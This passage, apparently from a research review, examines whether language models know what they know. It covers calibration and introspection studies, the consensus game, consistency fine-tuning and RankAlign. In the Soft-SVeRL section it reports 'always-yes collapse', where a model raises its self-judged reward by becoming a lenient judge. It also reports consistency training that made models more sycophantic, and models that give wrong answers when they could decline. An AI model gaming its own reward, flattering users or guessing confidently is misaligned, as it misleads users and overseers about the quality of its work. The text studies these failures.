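To separate the two, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining text. Model A was pretrained on four passes through a high-quality dataset. Model B was pretrained on one pass through the same dataset, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to predict its own P(IK) on trivia questions. The interesting test questions were those that only one model got right.

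| Average rating given by | Only A is right (650 questions) | Only B is right (826 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Model B | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave higher ratings to the questions that it could answer itself, by 5.5 points for A and 6.8 for B. If the ratings reflected only general difficulty, both models would be expected to give higher ratings to the same questions. The difference is therefore evidence, though weak, that the ratings reflect information specific to each model. Neither model's average rating reached 50%, even on the questions that it got right.

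A model could also learn to predict its own successes without looking inward. Each model had trained on its own record of successes and failures, and an outsider could learn from the same record that, say, A is good at geography. So the researchers also trained each model on the other's record. Both predicted A's successes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863, but B predicted its own successes better than A did, with 0.872 against 0.846.

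This mixed result may mean that B is a slightly better predictor in general, by x, and that each model has an advantage s in predicting itself. The two effects would then cancel on A's record (s − x ≈ 0) and add on B's (s + x ≈ 0.026), which makes s about 0.013 in AUROC.

This is a rough estimate from one pair of old models, but newer figures are similar. Ashuach and colleagues found the small advantage on factual questions on which two models differed, and it was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC for their three main models. It was absent in the early layers of the network and grew with depth, which would be consistent with later layers registering whether the model had retrieved a fact. There was no such pattern in mathematics, where a model's ability to solve a problem seems to depend on features of the problem that another model can detect equally well.

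If a model's ratings draw on its own knowledge, they should change when that knowledge changes. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven open models by training new facts into them and asking them, before each answer, whether they could answer the question correctly. All seven became more accurate, but in six the AUROC of these self-assessments fell. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while its AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Some models now rated themselves unable to answer questions that they would have got right. Larger Qwen models kept more of their AUROC but shifted towards overconfidence.

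Further training on the judgement itself reversed the drop and raised Qwen2.5-3B's score to 0.79. This suggests that a model learns to estimate its knowledge from cues, and has to relearn how those cues relate to its knowledge when the knowledge changes. But training on bare facts may also have made the models worse at yes-or-no questions of any kind, in which case the drop is weaker evidence about self-knowledge.

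### Tests of introspection

The same dispute occurs outside question answering, in research on introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies the same test, which requires a model to report on its own internal state better than another model with the same outside information.

*Looking Inward* (2024) reported that some models can be trained to predict features of how they would reply to a prompt, such as the reply's second character, better than other models trained on the same facts about them. But the trained models often failed when the reply was long, and they had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them. The training also didn't clearly improve their scores on other tests of self-knowledge.

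A model might also beat an outsider just because the outsider is very different from it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed a test around this problem in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". To measure each model's generating mode, they compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. To measure its judging mode, they asked it which sentence was better English, or whether a sentence was acceptable.

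Both methods were usually right about the grammar, but they agreed with each other only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.25. A model's stated judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random start. The more alike two models were, the better one's judgements predicted the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing beyond that. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result, even with random strings of words that have no right answer.

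Song and colleagues note that larger, closed models might do better, and knowledge of grammar may be harder to inspect than knowledge of facts. Still, their control sets a stricter standard for the positive results. Ashuach and colleagues compared models from different families, so some of the small advantage they found might also disappear in a comparison between nearly identical models.

Two studies give conflicting evidence on whether a model has knowledge of itself that other models lack. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour and each other's, using the same kind of data for both tasks. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well models' explanations of their answers helped to predict what the models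 would do on other inputs. The models' own explanations helped more than explanations from different models that had given the same answers, even when the other model was stronger.

Part of that advantage could come from the written reasoning that some models produce before answering, which the other model never saw, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which produce no such reasoning. This is the best recent evidence for privileged access to behaviour. However, the substitute explanations always came from a model in another family, and one from a closely related model might have worked just as well. Knowing why it gave an answer is also different from a model knowing whether the answer is right.

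### Whether models act on their confidence

A rating can also be studied by checking whether the model acts on it. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probability of future events and then had them bet on those events at the market's odds. At most 79% of a model's bets in any setting were on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models often bet against that side in a majority of cases. Most models had handled the same task well when the event was a fair coin toss, so the mismatch was not due to an inability to work out a bet.

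The models did somewhat better in two other tests. They were more likely to use a search tool when their confidence was low and to stand by an answer when it was high, but both relationships were moderate at best. Better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.17 between calibration and consistency. Confidence stated in words was much better calibrated than confidence read from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", but it matched the models' actions less well.

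*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that when wrong answers carried a penalty, models gave useful estimates of their confidence but still answered when, by those estimates, they should have declined. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that every model tested was overconfident about its chances of success, and that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through longer tasks.

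The most favourable evidence comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked models for 16 different replies about each of 500 cases in three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The researchers then tried to explain all the replies to a case with a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, the rule is

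log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z,

where α and β depend on the prompt and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They inferred z from some of the replies and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly between 80% and 95% of the time. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other replies together. Weaker models were much less coherent.

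This result may differ from Pal and colleagues' because the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, are more than a year newer than those that bet against themselves, and because the standards differ. A model that accepts bets only at better odds than its stated probability justifies is inconsistent by Pal and colleagues' measure but perfectly predictable by Smolin and Wilder's, since α can account for the difference. The strongest models also did well on the stricter standard. Their decisions changed close to the probability that the instructions implied, whether the prompt gave a threshold of 33%, a bet at 2 to 1, or a missed case counted as twice as bad as a false alarm.

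Coherence of this kind is agreement across 16 prompts, and like agreement between two, it doesn't show that the model's beliefs are true. A model that wrongly believes a player is the werewolf will give that a high probability, vote against the player and bet on it. A single model's beliefs can also shift. When Smolin and Wilder had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from which reasoning the model had just written. A model that judges its own answer in a fresh context may therefore hold a different belief than it did when it wrote the answer.

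### How often leading models guess

The most direct current measurement tests whether models decline to answer when they don't know something. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of difficult factual questions from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives them that option. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. At the start of November 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

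A low rate doesn't by itself prove self-knowledge, because a model that declined every question would score 0%, just as a judge that rejects everything never accepts an error. The rate also depends on how strongly training has rewarded guessing. The benchmark's net score adds points for right answers and subtracts them for wrong ones, so a model can't score well just by declining. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they were right barely more often than wrong. A year later, on a version with the easiest questions removed, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54.

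Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left about 10% without a full answer. That means it gave a wrong answer to roughly two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. The same arithmetic gives Gemini 4 Carbon about 59% right and 5% wrong, so it was far less likely to give a wrong answer when it didn't know the right one.

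## Making the two modes agree: the consensus game and consistency fine-tuning

When a model rejects its own answer, at least one of its two modes has made a mistake. Two methods from 2023 make the modes agree. The consensus game adjusts a model's answers and verdicts on a single question until they match, without changing the model. Consistency fine-tuning trains the model on cases where its modes already agree. Both raise agreement a great deal, so they show how accuracy changes when agreement rises.

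### A game that rewards agreement

Jacob and colleagues treat a question as a game between the generator and the judge. Both get a fixed list of candidate answers, either the options of a multiple-choice question or samples from the model. A round has three steps:

1. A fair coin toss sets a hidden label, "correct" or "incorrect", which only the generator sees.
2. The generator picks a candidate to match the label.
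3. The judge sees the candidate and guesses the label.

If the guess is right, both players score 1, and otherwise both score 0. Let G(y | v) be the probability that the generator picks candidate y when the label is v, and J(v | y) the probability that the judge guesses v on seeing y. Each player's expected score is then

½ Σ G(y | v) × J(v | y),

summed over both labels and all candidates. The answer key appears nowhere in this formula. The label "correct" is an instruction to the generator, and nothing checks whether the candidate it picks is true.

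Game theorists would look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. On the question of Barack Obama's birthplace, a generator and a judge that both treat Honolulu as correct and Nairobi as incorrect are in equilibrium because they always score 1, the maximum. The earlier example, with the two cities swapped, is also an equilibrium with a score of 1, so the payoff doesn't distinguish a truthful pair from one that has the answers backwards.

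There are more ways to agree on something false when there are more candidates. A judge can sort four candidates into a "correct" group and an "incorrect" group, neither of them empty, in 14 ways. The players get the full score with any of these if the generator picks from the matching group, but only one of the 14 puts the true answer alone in the "correct" group. Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2024), in *Truth or Deceit?*, proved a similar result for a variant that rewards the players only when both rank the candidates in the same order. With n candidates, this variant has n! equilibria, one for every possible order, so there are 24 for four candidates and more than 3.6 million for ten.

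The judge can call every candidate "correct" in this game too. If it does, and the generator ignores the label, the score is ½ and neither player can improve it alone.

### The pull of the first opinion

Since agreement can't pick out the truth, something else has to. Jacob and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the model's initial opinions. Each player now maximises

shared score − λ × (distance from its initial probabilities),

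where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that is zero when the probabilities are unchanged and grows as they move apart. A larger λ means a stronger pull.

The game's starting probabilities come from prompting the model. For the generator, Jacob and colleagues compare how likely each candidate is after "Answer:" and after "Incorrect Answer:". Say Nairobi has a probability of 0.4 after both prompts, while Honolulu has 0.3 after the first and 0.1 after the second. Ordinary generation would favour Nairobi. But dividing each candidate's probability after the first prompt by its total across both gives 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5, for Nairobi and 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75, for Honolulu, so the comparison favours Honolulu. This comparison happens before the game starts, and it matters a lot for the results.

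Jacob and colleagues solve the game by running 5,000 rounds. In each round, each player shifts towards the choices that score best against the other's average past play, while the penalty keeps it close to its initial probabilities. The rounds change only the probabilities of the candidates, not the model's weights.

The strength of the pull, λ, was 0.1 in most experiments. At equilibrium, the generator's odds between two candidates can differ from its initial odds by a factor of at most e^(1/(2λ)), or about 148. Initial odds of 200 to 1 for Nairobi would therefore still favour Nairobi whatever the judge's verdict, while a milder preference could be strengthened or reversed.

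Strengthening is easy to see with two candidates. Suppose both modes initially favour the same one by 70% to 30%, and lean equally far the other way when the label is "incorrect". Solving the equations with λ = 0.1 puts both modes at 99.7%. The result is identical whether the favoured candidate is Honolulu or Nairobi. (An equilibrium in which both modes have turned against their initial favourite also exists at this λ, with about 2% left on it. The search doesn't end up there because it starts from the initial opinions.)

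The consensus game's only information about which answer is right comes from the two modes' initial preferences. If both modes favour the same answer, even weakly, the game leads both to give it a high probability, whether it is correct or a common myth.

### When combining the modes helped and when it hurt

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters. These were the accuracies of the 13B model on four multiple-choice tasks:

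| Task | Generator | Generator after contrast | Judge | After the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 41.7% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 45.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 51.9% | 59.3% | 48.5% | 61.4% |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 47.9% | 58.9% | 55.1% | 62.8% |
| HHH (choosing the better reply) | 60.2% | 57.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |

The last column uses the judge's final ranking of the candidates, though the generator's final ranking gives almost the same figures.

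MMLU is the clearest case. The contrast between prompts had no effect and the two modes were about equally accurate, yet the game beat both by three points. That is only possible if the modes make different mistakes, and they did seem to differ a lot. Zhang, Zang and Kainz found that this model's two modes disagreed on 61% of MMLU questions and 59% of ARC-Challenge questions.

On ARC-Challenge, the game raised accuracy by 9.5 points over the plain generator, but the contrast alone accounts for 7.4 of those points, so the game itself added about two. Even this small gain is interesting, because the judge was much less accurate than the generator. At 48.5%, the judge was still far better than guessing among four options, and it was evidently right on some questions that the generator got wrong.

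HHH tests whether a model can pick which of two replies better fits the ideal of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The 13B judge was right 69.2% of the time and the contrasted generator only 57.9%. The game's default settings pull both players equally towards their initial probabilities, so the weaker generator lowered the judge's accuracy to 61.1%. In the 7B model both modes did well (67.4% for the contrasted generator, 70.1% for the judge), and the game reached 71.5%.

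The 13B result improved to 70.6% accuracy with λ set to 0.01 for the generator and 1.0 for the judge. At those settings the judge's odds can change by a factor of at most 1.65, while the generator's can move almost freely toward the judge's. The game then amounts to picking the answer the judge prefers, and its accuracy is close to the judge's own, with a difference of about three questions out of the roughly 200 in HHH. But choosing these settings requires knowing that the judge is more accurate than the generator on this task, which takes an answer key to find out.

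### The game on popular misconceptions

TruthfulQA is the harder test because its questions invite popular misconceptions, so the two modes may start out favoring the same wrong answer. Jacob and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and ranked them with each method. As a crude measure of truth, they passed the top answer if its wording overlapped more with the benchmark's true reference answers than with its false ones.

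| Model | Greedy answer | Contrast only | Judge only | After the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 33.4 | 34.9 ± 0.6 | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 33.1 | 34.6 ± 1.3 | 39.1 ± 1.4 | 39.8 ± 2.2 |

The greedy answer is what the model writes when it picks the most likely word at every step. The ranges are one standard deviation over five runs. The last column uses the generator's final ranking, which did slightly better here than the judge's.

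For the 7B model, the gain from the game is within the noise. For the 13B model, the gain is almost seven points and looks real, but the judge alone scored 39.1 and the game scored 39.8, a difference much smaller than the spread between runs. The improvement came from having a judge that was better than the generator at spotting misconceptions, and making the two agree added little or nothing to the judge's own opinion.

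Jacob and colleagues read these results as a sign that their method can mitigate inverse scaling, the tendency of larger models to do worse on this benchmark. The 13B model scored 5.2 points higher than the 7B model with the game, but it also scored 4.9 points higher with the judge alone, so the larger model's judge accounts for nearly all of the gain. The variant by Zhang and colleagues, which solves its game much faster, scored 35.1 and 40.0 with the 7B and 13B models, again only about a point above the judge.

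### Consistency against a coin toss

Li and colleagues also use a hidden random label, but to measure agreement. In the randomised test described earlier, they draw a number r, either +1 or −1, for each question. In one version, r determines whether the judge receives a right or a wrong answer. A model asked for both kinds of answer to 89541 − 9374, for example, might write 80167 and 98815. The judge receives one of these and replies "True" (+1) or "False" (−1). In the two-option version, r sets the order of the options. If the question asks for Bruce Willis's real first name, the generator might give "Walter" as its correct answer and "John" as a misleading one, and the judge picks between them.

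Generator–validator consistency, or GV-consistency, is the share of cases in which the judge's reply matches r. A judge that always gives the same reply scores about 50%.

However, the score depends on more than one ability. If the generator can't produce a convincing wrong answer on request, or accidentally produces a right one, an accurate judge will count as inconsistent. In the two-option version, both options may also be wrong. A generator that offered "Bruno" as correct and "John" as misleading would still count as consistent if the judge picked "Bruno".

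Li and colleagues measured this on six tasks in June 2023. GPT-3.5 averaged 79.1% consistency, higher than the more capable GPT-4 at 75.8%. Both averages leave out a task on harmful questions, to which the GPT models always gave the same stock reply. GPT-4 was consistent on 95.3% of trivia questions but on only 52.0% of tasks that conflicted with a persona it had to keep to, where random guessing would score 50%. Alpaca-30B, an open model, averaged 59.9%.

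### Training on the pairs that agree

Consistency fine-tuning turns this measurement into a filter. It needs questions but no answer key:

1. The model answers each question as generator and then gives its verdict as judge.
2. The researchers discard every case in which the verdict doesn't match r.
3. They train the original model to reproduce both the answers and the verdicts in the remaining cases.
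4. The newly trained model produces the data for the next round.

As a control, Li and colleagues also trained the model on all of its own answers and verdicts, which they call self-training. If filtering helps, the model trained on the filtered data should outperform this control.

The table gives the results for Alpaca-30B. The first three columns are averages over six tasks, with separate scores for the model as generator and as judge. The other two columns each cover one task. In plan arithmetic, the generator gets a sum such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 and must change exactly one number on the left to reach a new total, such as 52.

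| | Consistency | Generator, average | Judge, average | Generator, plan arithmetic | Judge, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.1% | 63.9% | 79.9% | 44.1% | 74.3% |
| Self-training | 63.4% | 64.2% | 81.1% | 43.4% | 74.5% |
| Round 1 | 85.9% | 76.4% | 87.2% | 63.1% | 86.9% |
| Round 2 | 93.0% | 77.5% | 88.3% | 62.5% | 85.4% |
| Round 3 | 94.1% | 73.9% | 88.4% | 47.5% | 82.9% |

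(The starting consistency is above 59.9% because the model now wrote out its reasoning on the two arithmetic tasks. GPT-4 graded the generator on three of the six tasks, so the generator's average mixes accuracy with another model's opinion.)

In the first round, consistency rose by 21 points and the model became much better at both answering and judging answers, while self-training produced almost no improvement. The gains in consistency also carried over to new material. A model trained on one set of trivia questions was consistent on 86.1% of questions from another set, up from 71.4%, and one trained on forty writing styles became more consistent on styles it had not seen.

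Between rounds one and three, average consistency rose from 85.9% to 94.1%, but accuracy fell on some tasks. The generator's accuracy on plan arithmetic dropped from 63.1% to 47.5%, most of the way back to where it had started, and the judge's accuracy on arithmetic dropped from 86.9% to 82.9%. Li and colleagues write that the later rounds keep performance at the same level, which is roughly true of the averages but not of these two tasks. Choosing a round by consistency alone would have meant picking round three, although the best generator on average came from round two.

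The gains dwindle because the filter can help only by discarding data, and it discards less as the model becomes more consistent. By the third round it was discarding about 7% of the cases. Training on the other 93% is close to self-training, which had not worked.

### How the same mistakes get through

The published scores also allow an estimate of how many wrong answers the judge was endorsing, a figure that Li and colleagues don't report.

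On trivia questions, the consistent answers scored about 10% higher than the inconsistent ones, which Li and colleagues offer as evidence that the filter keeps better data. Before training, 79.9% of the trivia cases were consistent and 66.3% of the answers were right. If the 10% means ten percentage points and applies before training, about 68.3% of the consistent answers were right. Filtering would then have improved the accuracy of the training data by only two points, leaving almost a third of it wrong. The judge would have agreed with about 82% of the generator's right answers and about 75% of its wrong ones.

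Trivia answers hardly improved, as one would expect with such a weak filter. Three rounds raised the generator's accuracy from 66.3% to 67.5%, slightly below the 68.4% that self-training reached. Consistency on trivia rose much more, from 79.9% to 96.4%. The judge then rejected the generator's answer on only 3.6% of questions, although 32.5% of the answers were marked wrong. It therefore accepted at least about 89% of the wrong answers, even if every answer it rejected was wrong. The true figure may differ somewhat, because the marking required an exact match and some answers marked wrong were probably correct but worded differently. The judge was also choosing between two of the generator's own suggestions rather than giving a plain verdict on one, so it had no correct option when both were false.

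The same reasoning works for arithmetic, where half of the cases ask for a deliberately wrong answer. After round three, 3.5% of all cases were inconsistent. Even if all of these fell in the half that asked for right answers, the judge accepted at least 93% of the answers in that half. Only 72.7% of those answers were right, so it must have accepted at least 74% of the wrong ones, assuming the two scores come from comparable questions. If so, the judge was learning to accept the generator's mistakes, which would explain its falling accuracy.

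The plan arithmetic result is stranger. The judge stayed about 96% accurate and consistency reached 97.0%, yet more than half of the generator's answers were wrong. An accurate judge should disagree with such a poor generator much more often. The prompts may explain this. The generator has to change exactly one number, but the judge only has to check whether the resulting sum adds up, so an answer that changes two numbers and adds up correctly breaks the rules of the task but still passes the judge. If that is what happened, the two modes came to agree on an easier problem than the one the researchers set. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues don't say which rule the wrong answers broke.

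### What co-training needs

Li and colleagues explain why agreement improves accuracy by comparing their method to co-training, an older way to learn from unlabelled data. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, used the example of finding university lecturers' home pages. One classifier uses the words on a page, and the other uses the words in links that point to it. A link that reads "my advisor" probably leads to a lecturer's page, so the second classifier can use such links to supply training examples for the first, and vice versa.

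Their theory needs two conditions. Either view has to be enough, in principle, to classify a page correctly. And the two views have to be independent given the true class. Once you know that a page belongs to a lecturer, the words on it must tell you nothing more about the words in the links. In symbols, with x₁ and x₂ for the two views,

P(x₁ | x₂, class) = P(x₁ | class).

Blum and Mitchell proved that, under these conditions and if the classes are learnable from noisy labels, unlabelled data alone is enough to bring a classifier only slightly better than chance to any desired accuracy. They remark that the strength of this result is some reason to doubt the assumption, even for web pages, where different people usually write the page and the links to it.

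Suppose two classifiers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If each is right only 60% of the time, the answers they agree on are right 69% of the time. At 50%, agreement makes no difference, and at 40%, only 31% of the agreed answers are right. But if the two always make the same errors, they agree on every question, so the agreed answers are no more accurate than either classifier alone. Blum and Mitchell also note that unlabelled data may provide no useful information if the two views are always identical.

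A generator and a judge that share their weights fit the independence condition poorly, because the same false belief can cause errors in both. The judge's prompt also contains the generator's answer, so the two "views" overlap by design. On trivia, before any training for agreement, the judge agreed with an estimated 75% of the wrong answers, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between the two options at random.

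Co-training doesn't strictly need full independence. Later theory requires only that the views are not too strongly correlated, so that one classifier is sometimes confident where the other isn't. This may be why the first round worked so well on arithmetic, where writing down a result and checking it step by step can go wrong in different places. Li and colleagues argue that both modes improve when they have different strengths, as on arithmetic, but that when one is much stronger, the agreeing cases mostly reflect the stronger mode and only the weaker one can learn from them. On trivia and on rewriting text in a given style, the judge improved while the generator ended up no better than with self-training.

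Even perfect independence doesn't solve the problem of the swapped cities. Blum and Mitchell note in a footnote that four pairs of classifiers would still agree on every example: one pair is always right, one is always wrong, one always outputs yes and one always outputs no. Unlabelled data can't distinguish these pairs, so finding the right one requires a slight initial bias towards the truth, which the model's initial probabilities provide in the consensus game.

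### A model that starts out too weak

The lean can also be too slight for the filter to help both the generator and the judge. Li and colleagues repeated the first round with the smaller Alpaca-7B on two tasks. On rewriting text in a given style, consistency rose from 60.7% to 82.2% and the judge improved from 63.1% to 75.4%, but the generator fell from 61.2% to 59.8%. On harmful questions, consistency rose from 58.1% to 71.2% and the generator improved. The judge also improved, from 82.4% to 85.1%, but self-training, which doesn't use the filter, raised it to 89.9%.

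Li and colleagues suspect that the 7B model was too inaccurate at the start, so the cases on which its modes agreed were still of low quality. That fits the calculation for independent classifiers, in which agreement is much weaker evidence of correctness at 60% accuracy than at 80%. But it doesn't fully explain the result, because the 7B model's harmful-question judge started at 82.4%, only a few points below the 30B model's 85.7%, and the 30B judge did benefit from the filter. Two tasks and one small model are too little evidence to locate the threshold, or to tell whether it depends on accuracy at all rather than on how different the two modes' errors are.

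### When the verdict is the reward

Consistency fine-tuning uses the judge to choose training data. A more aggressive version uses the judge's verdict as the reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Cohere's Command R7B. The model wrote replies to instructions with requirements such as a length limit or a banned word, then judged its own replies against a checklist. Reinforcement learning made replies more likely the more checklist items the model judged them to meet. Simple rules can check such requirements, so the researchers could compare the model's judgements with whether the replies actually met them.

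After 400 training steps, the measured reward had risen, but the model's score on IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions, had dropped from 73.9% to 55.1%. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse. If the judge has its own fixed weights, the generator can raise its reward only by writing replies that the judge already scores highly. If they share weights, the reward can also rise because the judge becomes more lenient, and nothing in the training favours better replies over a more lenient judge. They add that the generator and the judge start with the same biases, so the judge is likely to be overconfident about the replies that the generator most readily produces.

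Freezing the judge prevents the collapse but doesn't improve the model. With a fixed copy of the initial model as judge, the IFEval score was 73.8% after 200 steps, the same as at the start. The model's own judgements contained nothing useful that training could extract, at least for this model and these instructions.

Dash and colleagues got no benefit until they brought in outside information. They trained the judge on examples with known verdicts and penalised it for approving items in replies that had failed overall. This raised the IFEval score to 75.6% after 100 steps. Also training on the judge's own repeated verdicts on new replies raised it to 76.3%, and asking for eight verdicts per item instead of three raised it to 77.0%.

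Li and colleagues' randomised labels would expose this kind of collapse, but not a judge that rejects deliberate errors and accepts sincere ones.

Some researchers want to go much further in this direction. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency in general, across rewordings, logical consequences and descriptions of their own behaviour. One form of their proposal is to maximise

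L + λ × (expected consistency),

where the consistency term is 0 for related answers that fit together and −1 for answers that don't, and L is an ordinary training objective. They keep L, with its real data or rewards, "to prevent trivial solutions". L can also be a penalty for straying from a reference model, which is the form it takes in the consensus game (one of the proposal's authors, Jacob Andreas, also worked on the game). The two choices are far apart when it comes to truth. Real data can correct a mistake that the model starts with, whereas a reference model with the same mistake will hold it in place. Pres and colleagues also acknowledge an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, that is, more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

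A recent comparison suggests that training on correctness labels works better than training on agreement. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, which mainly proposes a way to train on score rankings, also retested a variant of consistency fine-tuning on newer Gemma and Qwen models. This variant counts the two modes as agreeing about a candidate reply if both score it above their average or both score it below. Training on the agreeing cases improved the generator's ranking of right replies over wrong ones in five of six settings. In the sixth, Gemma 2 9B on IFEval, its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.59. Ordinary training on examples with correctness labels did better in all six.

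The variant's trouble on IFEval may come partly from comparing raw generator scores. A raw score is the probability of the whole reply, and short, generic replies get high probabilities whether or not they follow the instruction. In one case, the generator scored a brief email that lacked most of the ten requested placeholders well above a longer email that had them all.

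## What the scores of a fully consistent model would look like

As the email example shows, the two modes' scores are hard to compare because a generator has to divide a total probability of 1 among all possible replies, while a judge rates each reply separately and can rate every right one near 1. To tell whether the two modes disagree, we need to know what their scores would look like if they agreed perfectly. One group of researchers proposed an answer in 2025, and their July 2026 revision implies that some of the measured disagreement isn't real.

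### One ranking for all the candidates

Most tests of agreement check whether a model, acting as judge, accepts the answers it is most likely to generate. But people also use models to judge answers from other sources, including answers the model would rarely give. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that the model's scores as generator and as judge should rise and fall together over the whole set of candidate answers.

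To measure this, they turn each mode's probability p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 when the scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation.

The main model was Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. When asked whether a poodle is a mammal, it leaned towards yes, but "mammal" was a fairly unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of", ranking 554th among all the examples. Conversely, "fruit" was the most likely word after "Olives are a kind of", but the model answered no when asked whether olives are fruit.

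Across all such category questions, the correlation was 0.76. It was 0.58 for judging whether one word can replace another in a sentence, 0.19 for trivia and 0.06 for predicting the last word of a passage. A high correlation is harder to reach on the last two sets because they contain only correct answers, so a model can't raise the correlation by scoring right answers above wrong ones. Among just the right answers to the category questions, the correlation was 0.55.

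Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models to close the gap. Their method takes two question-answer pairs, checks which answer the generator gives the higher probability, and makes the judge more likely to say "yes" to that answer. The correlation rose by 0.32 on average and reached 0.94 on the category questions.

Training sometimes greatly reduced accuracy. On trivia, it raised the correlation of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 0.19 to 0.65, but the share of right answers that the model's judge accepted fell from 64% to zero. Correlation doesn't reflect this failure because it doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores. If you subtract 10 from all of the judge's log-odds, the judge will reject nearly everything, but the correlation will stay the same.

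On trivia, consistency fine-tuning raised the share of the generator's answers that Gemma-2-2B's judge accepted from 81% to 99.9%. The correlation only rose from 0.19 to 0.20, so the judge may simply have learned to accept nearly every answer.

### Right answers that people rarely give

Three of the four researchers later argued in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* that raw scores shouldn't be expected to correlate. Suppose someone asks for an example of a noble gas. Helium and oganesson, a synthetic element that few people mention, are both correct. A good judge rates both near 1, but a good generator says "helium" far more often. Their raw scores can match only if the generator says "oganesson" as often as "helium" or the judge rates oganesson lower. RankAlign trains the judge to follow the generator, so it pushes the judge towards the lower rating.

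The same thing happens with different names for one answer. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both right, but people say "heart attack" more often. Different wordings of the same idea compete for a limited amount of probability, an effect that Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named in *Surface Form Competition*. They found that GPT-3 correctly preferred "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but preferred "Canada" when the right option read "U.S. of A."

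Reversing the questions demonstrated the effect. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than the better answer, "it was 3 AM". In the reversed version, GPT-3 scored the words "the bar closed" after each reason, and they were more likely after the 3 AM one. Changing 3 AM to 3:30 AM made the answer about 50 times less likely in the original version but made hardly any difference in the reversed one.

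Most questions can't be reversed this neatly, so Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". For the largest GPT-3, this correction raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33% to 58%. On an easier set of school science questions, where stock phrases are often right, it lowered accuracy from 74% to 63%.

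Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that the correction also penalises an answer for being right about many different questions. They worked out when competition between wordings can change a model's choice. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for other wordings, so "puddle" would lose even if all of that belonged to its synonyms. When the prompt listed the options, almost all the probability went to them, and the correction usually made the strongest models less accurate.

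### The odds of a consistent agent

Dividing by a word's frequency is a sensible heuristic, but it doesn't determine what the two modes' scores should be. The 2026 paper derives those scores for an idealised agent that always acts on its beliefs. Language models don't always do this, but we can compare them with the agent.

The agent isn't sure which answers are right, so it assigns probabilities to different possible lists of right answers. One list of noble gases might have all seven, and another might leave out oganesson. It uses the lists as follows:

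- As judge, it rates an answer by adding up the probabilities of the lists that contain it.
- As generator, it draws a list according to those probabilities and gives one of the answers on it, usually a common one.
- When someone asks for a wrong answer, it draws a list in the same way and gives an answer that isn't on it.

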